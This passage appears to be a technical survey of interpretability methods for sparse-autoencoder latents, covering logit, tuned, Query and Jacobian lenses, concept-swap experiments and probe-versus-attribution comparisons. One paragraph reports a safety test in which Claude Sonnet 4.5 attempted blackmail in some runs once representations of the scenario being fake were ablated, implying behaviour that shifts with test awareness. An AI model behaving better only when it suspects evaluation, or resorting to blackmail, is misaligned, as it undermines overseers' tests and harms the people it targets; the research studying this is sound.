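The reconstruction error explains this reversal. In the example, the activation barely changes, but the SAE replaces 3 units of one direction with 3 units of another. The reconstruction jumps, and the reconstruction error jumps the opposite way. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing cancelled the jump in the reconstruction. Much of the switching between latents is thus a change in how the SAE represents an almost unchanged activation. Researchers need the margin graph to predict which latents will be active, but it could mislead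 them about what the network will do.

For many purposes, a graph isn't even faster than rerunning the layer. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds to predict 48 ablations at one position, while an exact rerun of the layer took 2.93 milliseconds. This comparison covers a single layer of a small model, whereas the argument for using gradients concerns large models and long paths. On longer paths, however, reconstruction error again makes the predictions less accurate. Li predicted the effect of an ablation two layers later by first converting the change at the middle layer into latents. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It fell to 0.053 when Li carried the change through both layers as an ordinary activation vector and converted it into latents only at the end.

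## Reading a direction as words

Ablations and gradient estimates give a latent's effect on an output that the researcher chose beforehand, such as the logit difference between two verbs. When nobody yet knows what a latent does, it is more useful to estimate its effect on every token in the vocabulary and look at the top of the list. A lens produces such a list. It multiplies an activation or decoder direction by a matrix that stands in for the remaining layers, then by the unembedding matrix W_U, and ranks the tokens by score. Lenses differ mainly in the first matrix.

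### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, leaves the first matrix out:

scores for an activation = W_U norm(h)

scores for a latent = W_U d_i

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before unembedding. The latent's amount doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. The calculation needs no text and only one multiplication per latent. Olmo and colleagues used this calculation to find the tokens a latent should promote when they steered with that latent.

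The logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it went straight to the output. The residual stream carries the vector to the end, but later layers also react to it. For example, in a two-dimensional stream where the unembedding row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1), the logit lens gives the decoder direction (1, 0) a score of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If a later layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, the vector that reaches the output is (1, 2), and the latent promotes "dog" twice as strongly as "cat".

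The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the missing layers with a learned matrix A and a learned offset b:

scores = W_U norm(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b at each layer until the scores match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. A close match means that the activation predicts the output, but the prediction may rest on a correlation that the later layers don't use. The tuned lens is also poorly suited to single latents. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) attributes this to the tuned lens being trained on whole activations, which differ in length and structure from one decoder direction. The offset b makes this worse by adding the same scores to every latent's list.

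### Query Lens

Lee and colleagues put the later layers back in. When a small change reaches an attention or MLP part, the part's output changes by its Jacobian J times that change. The residual stream then carries both the original change and the response, so each part multiplies the change by I + J, where I is the identity matrix. If J_1 to J_n are the Jacobians of all the parts after the SAE, the scores are

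W_U (I + J_n) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path through the network. The term that contains only identity matrices is the logit lens, and the other terms are indirect effects. In the example above, the direct term contributes (1, 0) and the later layer contributes (0, 2). The Jacobians come from a reference text, so the result is a gradient estimate, as in attribution patching, but it covers all tokens at once.

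Another version of Query Lens works backwards from the encoder direction to the input. If the current token is x, it scores every possible replacement t by

e_i · P (E_t − E_x) / ‖E_t − E_x‖,

where E_t and E_x are the two tokens' embeddings and P is the product of the factors I + J for the parts up to the SAE. The highest-scoring tokens are those whose substitution should do most to raise the latent's pre-activation.

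To test the lists, Lee and colleagues took the top 25 tokens for hundreds of latents in four small language models. They steered each latent after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The table gives the percentage of those tokens that each method had listed:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
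| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 12.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Zero ablation | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Setting the latent to 1, 5 or 10 (best result) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Query Lens did best on all four models, but its best score amounts to fewer than four of the 25 tokens, compared with about three for the logit lens. Its relative advantage grew with distance from the output, as expected if it captures the effects of the layers in between. The gain was larger on the input side, where the encoder version listed 14–39% of the tokens on which the latents fired most strongly, while the logit lens listed at most 12%.

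The two middle rows of the table are exact finite differences, but they predicted the effect of steering less well than a slope did. This doesn't mean slopes are more accurate in general, because zero ablation measures a step between zero and the latent's usual amount, while the test steered to other amounts. When Lee and colleagues set the latent to a fixed amount, 1 worked best on GPT-2 small and 10 on the other models.

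They also propose that each later layer reads latents through its own low-dimensional subspace. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a rank-64 matrix that predicts the later layer's response to 1,000 decoder directions. The column spaces of two matrices overlapped much more when the matrices shared a later layer. However, a matrix's column space contains its outputs, so the overlap shows that a layer writes its responses into a similar subspace wherever the latent comes from. Testing the claim about reading would require comparing the matrices' row spaces.

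### The Jacobian lens

A slope from a single text mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to do in that text. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which averages the slopes over many texts. They build it for a layer ℓ as follows:

1. Run a text through the model and choose a position t.
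2. Compute the Jacobian of the final-layer activation at a position t′ with respect to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The position t′ can be t itself or any later one.
3. Average these Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's pretraining text.

The result is a single square matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Applying the lens to an activation gives

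probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix turns this back into the logit lens. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token w. If u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, its lens vector is

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w.

For a decoder direction d, the score v_w · d has an exact meaning. Let F_w be the token's score at position t′ without the final rescaling, F_w = u_w · h_final,t′. Then

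v_w · d = average over contexts and positions of the limit of [F_w(h + εd) − F_w(h)] / ε as ε → 0.

This is the limit of the forward difference quotient as the step shrinks to zero, averaged over the data used to fit the lens. It gives the average effect of steering very slightly along d, so it misses effects that appear only after a larger step, such as those beyond an activation plateau. Opposite effects in different contexts also cancel. This may be common, since Hoang and colleagues found very few latents that push the logits in one shared direction.

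Applying the lens to a whole activation h, by computing J_ℓ h, also assumes that the average slope holds all the way from zero to h. For example, suppose that three activations lie along one direction, at t = 1, 2 and 3, and that token A's score is t² while token B's is 3.5t. B has the higher score in all three cases. But the slopes of A's score are 2, 4 and 6, which average 4, so the lens gives A a score of 4t and ranks it above B every time.

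The readouts are still informative in practice. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and show the next token in the last few. In between, the lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers show "spider". For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5 show 21, then 42, then 49.

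Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens gives similar readouts in the last several layers and captures much of the same content in the middle layers, though less reliably. The tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. Their qualitative results stayed the same when they fixed the attention weights, left out effects on later positions or changed the number of texts.

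### Sparse coding with fixed directions

The J-lens vectors form a dictionary, since there are more tokens than dimensions and the vectors overlap. Gurnee and colleagues use them to write an activation as a sparse sum:

h ≈ Σ c_w v_w, with c_w ≥ 0 and at most k of the c_w different from zero.

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. Gradient pursuit, a search procedure that adds directions one at a time and readjusts the amounts, finds the amounts for a given activation. Unlike an SAE's directions, those of the J-space come from their average effect on the output, and only the amounts are fitted to the activation.

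This gives every direction a label from the start but restricts the dictionary. In the basic method, a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own, and neither does a property that never consistently affects word choice. The model can also use several vectors together for one concept. After Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine".

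In the middle layers, about 25 vectors typically improved the reconstruction more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, which would be a very poor reconstruction for an SAE. Most of the activation therefore lies outside the J-space, and the question is whether the small part inside matters more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

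### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the readout contained "Soccer". They calculated the amounts c_s and c_t of the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in each activation and exchanged them. This is the edit

Δ = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s),

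which leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. If the activation contains 3 units of v_s and 1 unit of v_t, the edited one contains 1 and 3. After this swap at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

They repeated the test with target words that were outside the model's top ten answers before the swap. With the pure lens vectors, the target reached the top five in 88% of trials. They then derived directions for the same concepts without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this concept vector into the closest sum of 16 lens vectors and the remainder:

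| Direction of the swap | Target in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. The remainder had little effect, and that effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens amounts at their original values throughout the network. The effect therefore came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

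All the edits had the same length, so the experiment compares effects per unit of length. In the original vector, the J-space part has 6–7% of the variance and about a quarter of the length, so the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The J-space part is also guaranteed some advantage, because the lens selects directions for their effect on word scores and the test measures which word the model outputs.

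Swaps in the middle of a chain of reasoning are less open to this objection. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" on the prompt about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal is the answer. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", but swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer.

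The J-space part was less dominant in these tasks. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the unspoken concept from other prompts that imply it. Swapping the direction's J-space part, which had 10–15% of the variance, gave the intended answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the lens amounts were held fixed. Most of the information about the concept thus lies outside the J-space, but it seems to affect the answer mainly through the J-space.

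A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's output on a given task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the question. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of the passage, and changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

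### SAE latents as combinations of lens vectors

The same sparse coding works on an SAE's decoder direction:

d_i ≈ Σ c_w v_w.

If a few related words fit a latent's direction well, they describe what the latent promotes on average. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE latents align with the J-space. The rest mostly handle syntax and low-level bookkeeping. An unreadable list of words is therefore weak evidence against a latent, because the latent may have a function that no single word expresses.

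They also tested whether the network responds differently to the readable latents. They ranked latents by the kurtosis of their readouts, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. They then scaled each decoder direction to length 1, fed it into the next layer's MLP, and divided the length of the output by the length for random directions. The latents with the highest kurtosis had the largest ratios, and those in the bottom half had ratios close to 1. For the J-lens vectors, the ratio rose to about 10 in the middle layers.

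This difference is partly due to how the lens works. The matrix J_ℓ includes the slopes of the next MLP, so the lens vectors are biased towards directions to which that MLP responds strongly. Also, an isolated direction isn't an activation that the MLP would normally receive. More surprisingly, in some of the layers where readouts first become meaningful, the top 1% of SAE latents had larger outputs than the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the SAE found some of the underlying directions more accurately because it isn't restricted to single tokens. If so, the two dictionaries complement each other, since the lens can describe in words the directions that the SAE finds.

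### Two mathematical accounts

Why an average of slopes should work on whole activations at all is a question that two groups have answered in different ways. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the J-lens with linear regression. Let y be the average of the final activations at the current and later positions. The linear prediction of y from h with the smallest squared error has the form

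y ≈ W h + b, where W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian equals W exactly if the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution. The lens would then be the best linear prediction of the model's eventual output.

If the input isn't Gaussian, the regression slope can differ from the average slope. For example, let y = x², with slope 2x, and let x have mean 1 and variance 1. The average slope is 2 for any such distribution. The regression slope is also 2 if x is Gaussian, but it is 4 if x follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side.

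The theorem also leaves two problems. First, the lens omits the offset b, which shifts the scores in the same way for every activation at a layer, so some words may rank high or low throughout that layer for reasons unrelated to the activation. Second, the theorem treats y as a function of h alone, but the final activations also depend on the rest of the text. Yan and colleagues give one formula for the error due to non-Gaussian activations and another for the error due to curvature that no linear map can capture. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which could explain why readouts from early layers are noisy.

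Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total squared slope. These pairs either linked a position to itself or its close neighbours, or involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. When only the top 20% of pairs were used, an expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words in an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7. Using only the top 1% lowered the average to 16.5. Results on prompts that required several reasoning steps did not improve at any setting that kept only the strongest pairs. They describe the work as still in progress.

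Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian assumption. Transformer activations have heavy tails, and a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average of Jacobians needn't resemble any individual Jacobian. Instead of asking what the lens approximates, they ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction d of length 1, they show that

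‖J_ℓ d‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The magnitude a is the average length of the network's response to a small step along d. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging over later positions. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of that remaining length that is left after also averaging over texts. If the response has length 1 at each of two later positions but the two responses are perpendicular, their average has length 0.71, so ρ_τ is 0.71. If a response has length 3 in every text but points in opposite directions in two equal groups of texts, ρ_c is zero and the response does not show up in the lens. A response of length 1 that points the same way at every later position and in every text keeps its full length.

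On this account, a small share of the variance is not an argument against the J-space, because none of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along d. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can have arbitrarily low or high variance. An SAE, by contrast, lowers its reconstruction error most by covering directions of high variance, so the two methods could pick out different directions even if both worked perfectly.

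They tested the theory by training a two-layer transformer to predict the next token in synthetic sequences whose tokens depended on three hidden variables. They could separately vary how long a variable persisted, how quickly it rotated through its values and how much its effect depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. They also proposed a family of lenses that give later positions alternating weights and so pick up information that changes quickly from token to token, such as syntax. None of these tests involved a language model trained on natural text.

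The two accounts conflict less than the objection suggests. The product of three factors follows from the definition of the lens and holds for any distribution, so it is the more reliable guide to which directions the lens favours. But it doesn't show whether multiplying J_ℓ by a whole activation yields the right words. Regression would justify that step only to the extent that the Gaussian assumption holds. Applying the J-lens therefore has a clearer theoretical basis for a decoder direction than for an activation.

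### A failed replication on GPT-2

One independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 small and medium found that it did worse than the logit lens. The main test measured how high each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands.

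A programming error in the slopes is an unlikely explanation. A finite-difference check, which changed activations slightly and reran the network, agreed with the computed slopes to within about one part in a million. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix also reproduced the logit lens exactly. The initial fit used only 30 texts, but 150 texts gave nearly the same result. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the early-layer rank from about 8,300 to 400, which suggests that a few unusual positions had dominated the average. The improved rank was still much worse than the logit lens's.

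The test favours a lens that predicts the next token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues value the J-lens for showing intermediate steps. They also report near-zero next-token accuracy in the early layers of their own models. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to discount because its definition includes effects on later positions. GPT-2 may be a special case, since the logit lens works unusually well on it and the model may be too small for the multi-step reasoning in which the J-lens is most useful. The replication is good evidence that the J-lens isn't an improvement on every model, but it provides little evidence about the models on which the swap experiments succeeded.

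The replication also revealed a flaw in scoring lenses by average rank, since a lens can get a good average rank by listing common tokens regardless of the activation. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries of J_ℓ, the J-lens scored best at 7 of the 11 layers. But its top-ranked tokens were all generic filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different ones appeared across the 60 prompts.

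### Dependence on the fitting text

The J-lens also depends on the texts over which researchers average the slopes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one J-lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese word for London.

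Across 80 prompts and four layers in the language model Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts disagreed on the top token in 64–100% of cases, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed in only 1–10%. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed in 51–80%, and using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference. English and German lenses disagreed in up to 87% even though the two languages share a script, so a difference in script isn't the only cause.

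To find out whether the different words had anything in common, He and colleagues trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. It writes each token's row as

u_w = μ + Σ a_w,i q_i + error,

where μ is the average row, the q_i are learned directions and the a_w,i are the amounts for token w. If x is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, direction i contributes a_w,i (q_i · x) to the token's score. These contributions, the share of μ and the error add up exactly to the score. On a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash, for example, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in the small model Qwen3.5-2B. The learned directions accounted for 20.43 of this, led by several related to software defects, and the error for −0.06.

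The English and Chinese lenses often produced different words from the same direction. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, their top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, but the same direction made the largest contribution on 75% of prompts. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the same direction made the largest contribution in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral-3-8B. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using different words for similar content, but a substantial part does not. The directions also depend on the dictionary's size and random seed, a usual weakness of SAEs.

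Reading directions as words can suggest that multilingual models "think in English". Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is good evidence that the model used those directions. But if the English and Chinese words for "big" share a direction, a vector with either label could have the same effect, so the label doesn't show which language the model computes in.

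The choice of text could also affect safety tests. In a scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readouts. When they ablated the vectors for these and similar words, the model called the scenario a test 3% of the time instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. He and colleagues propose fitting lenses on texts that discuss oversight more or less often, to see whether such readouts change while the activations stay the same.

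## Whether what activates a latent predicts what it does

Researchers usually find a latent by looking at when it fires, then edit it to change the model's output. For example, they might ablate the latent that correlates best with wrong answers, hoping the model will give fewer of them. This works only if observational evidence, meaning the activations and outputs that natural prompts produce, predicts the effect of an edit.

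Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a case where what activated a latent did not predict what it did. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked latents by a statistical score for how closely each latent's activation is associated with the probability of the right answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as long. First-order attribution predicted both changes closely. The example is an illustration, not a test, because the selection rule required a case where latents chosen by attribution had the larger effect.

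### Why natural prompts leave the effect open

Guo and colleagues also prove that observational evidence can't in general determine the effect of an edit. A network with two-dimensional activations shows why. Suppose two natural prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1 and 3. The function

F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + t x_2

fits both prompts for every value of t, because x_2 is zero on both. Any statistic computed from these activations and outputs, such as a correlation or the weights of a probe, is therefore the same for every t. But steering by (0, 1) changes the output by exactly t, which could be 5, 0 or −5. The prompts determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

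The general argument is that if the average edit is not a linear combination of differences between natural activations, one can add a term to F that changes nothing on natural prompts but gives the edit any effect. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group covered at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them.

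With enough varied text, the differences could cover the whole space, and this theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also applies only to what one can infer from activations and outputs. Researchers who have the network can compute its gradients, which supply the missing information. The result is a reason to measure effects directly, but it doesn't prove that observational evidence is always misleading.

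### Three reasons why a probe can be wrong

Most discovery scores only rank latents and don't predict the size of an effect. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that relates the output to the activation's projection onto a latent's decoder direction at the final token. They multiply the line's slope by the average edit and call the result the probe-implied change. The attribution is the average of g · Δ over prompts, as in attribution patching. The gap between the two has exactly three parts:

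probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A regression line fits the output across prompts, while the effect of a small edit depends on the slope at each prompt. In the earlier example with y = x² and an exponentially distributed x, the regression slope was 4 and the average slope was 2, so the residual for an edit of size 1 is 2.

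The omitted-variable term arises when the edit changes only part of what varies together on natural prompts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural prompts, and only the second affects the output, with a slope of 1. A probe on the first coordinate also has a slope of 1, but steering that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Feature splitting and absorption could both cause this, since they spread one concept over latents whose activations depend on each other.

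The third part, the covariance between the edit and the slope, matters only if the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose a latent's activation is 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output's slope along its direction is 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. Ablation changes the output by −2 on half the prompts, or −1 on average. The average edit, −1, times the average slope, 0.5, gives −0.5, and the covariance adds the other −0.5. Depending on the model, Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 17–52% of the cases they examined, and that including it reversed the sign of the attribution in 4–26%.

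### How often the predictions were right

They tested both predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and eleven tasks such as factual recall and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

The probe does worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but much of the shortfall comes from the scoring. A prediction of zero counts as a miss, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final token, the only position it uses. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a negligible probe-implied change but a non-negligible attribution.

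A fairer comparison uses probes that average over all positions, which removes nearly all of this blindness. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–17% of cases on Llama and in 34–54% on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Guo and colleagues then tested how often each method gave its top rank to the latent with the largest response to steering, per unit of step. The table shows the counts out of 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed about 3.3 times.

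| Size of the steering step | Discovery score | Probe slope | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five times the maximum activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Attribution's advantage shrinks as the steps get larger, as expected, because attribution measures a slope. The comparison also favours attribution because the gradients and the steering responses come from the same prompts. Ablating whole sets of latents on held-out prompts avoids this problem. In those ablations, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the original discovery score in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty interval for the average difference included zero.

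The observational and interventional evidence conflicted enough to change which latents a researcher would choose. The test covers one layer per model, and only 23 pairs of latent and task on Llama. It measures only the log-probability of the right answer, so a latent with a larger effect is not necessarily better for other purposes.

### Detecting a word and promoting it

A latent can respond to one thing and promote another. To measure the difference, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a latent's decoder direction. They then compute two scores:

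- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that are also on the list.
- The output score measures whether amplifying the latent promotes the listed tokens. The edit raises the latent by ten times the highest activation of any latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

If r is the rank of the best-placed listed token, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the output score is

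(1 − r/V) p after the edit − (1 − r/V) p before it.

For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

One latent in layer 8 fired on forms of the word "primary", which were also at the top of its list. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. A latent in layer 22 whose list consisted of forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent text about hair.

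Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and latents in the layers between scored low on both. Few latents scored high on both.

Part of this disagreement follows from next-token prediction. A latent that promotes "hair" has to fire before the word appears, so its strongest inputs will often be other words. It can have a coherent role and still have an input score of zero. At high strength, the "primary" latent made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary", but its output score didn't capture this effect. A low output score therefore means that a latent doesn't promote the words on its logit-lens list, not that it has no effect. Latents that act mainly through later layers could easily score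 low on both measures, because the logit lens skips those layers.

The output score is still useful for choosing latents to steer with. Without selection, 20 tokens of steered text contained 0.5–0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1–1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant gain. Selecting only for later layers gave about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond the choice of layer. But the test is somewhat circular, because the selection and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens.

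If what activates a latent differs from what it does, a good description should cover both. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual method, which describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, with two methods based on its effect on the output. They tested whether each description predicted the latent's inputs and its effects. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. The input-based and output-based descriptions were often related, but each left out something the other contained. The output-based ones were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither had alone.

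### Comparing whole SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are at least better for steering on average. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the automated score described earlier. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

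They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The rankings agreed weakly, with a τ of 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ was 0.54 at about 50 active latents) and disappeared among those with more than 500 active latents.

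Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage gain in its steering score was −0.069, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents.

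The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score as well as the final one. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but ends with a higher score. Testing whether interpretability matters among selected latents would require correlating it with their final steering scores. The study also compares averages over whole SAEs, so neither result shows whether an easily described latent steers better than one in the same dictionary that is hard to describe.

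### A probe for truth

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. The model had instructions to answer deceptively, and its output was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". If w is the probe's direction, its reading can be split up among the SAE's latents:

w · h ≈ Σ z_i (w · d_i), up to a constant.

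They ranked latents by the alignment |w · d_i| and, separately, by the average absolute slope of the model's output with respect to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Neither ranking takes into account how strongly a latent fires. For a third selection, they trained a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's reading from the full products z_i (w · d_i). The table shows what happened when they ablated 16 latents of each kind:

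| Latents ablated | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest slope | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents with the highest alignment affected the probe more than those high in both rankings, but they affected the model's answers less. The size of the edit can't explain their smaller effect on the answers, since ablating them removed more than twice as much of the activation's length as ablating the others.

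The poor result for slopes need not conflict with the success of attribution in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, because attribution also takes the latent's amount into account, which the ranking by Tiwari and colleagues leaves out. A latent with a steep slope has no effect when ablated if its amount is zero.

The best selection method used only the probe and natural activations, without any gradients of the model. Ablating the 16 latents it chose changed nearly as many answers as removing the entire probe direction, which changed 18.1%. Selecting latents from observational evidence therefore worked poorly when the evidence was alignment alone, but fairly well when it also included how strongly the latents activated. This is compatible with the non-identification theorem, which rules out guaranteed success but still allows good guesses. The result may also depend on the probe's direction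 having an effect on the answers, which is not true of every accurate probe.

Ablating 16 latents that were high in both rankings changed 86 of the model's answers to 800 statements from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the answers more honest. These latents push the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true. These results come from one layer of one model.

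### Latents that predict mistakes

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters for latents that predict wrong answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers trained on latents at the end of the prompt gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one about 71% of the time.

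Such latents may only track the format. For instance, a latent that fires whenever the right answer is labelled A would predict mistakes in a model that avoids the letter A. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore varied the templates and the order of the options. They removed latents that depended strongly on the template, the option order, the letter of the right answer, or features of the text such as topic. After further filters, 55 latents remained for the main interventions.

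They ablated or steered each latent at the tokens of the question or the options, and measured the change in the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. The selected latents changed the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. Intervening on the selected latents also corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. But in about 41,000 of these interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. At the last token of the prompt, the selected latents moved the margin less than random ones did.

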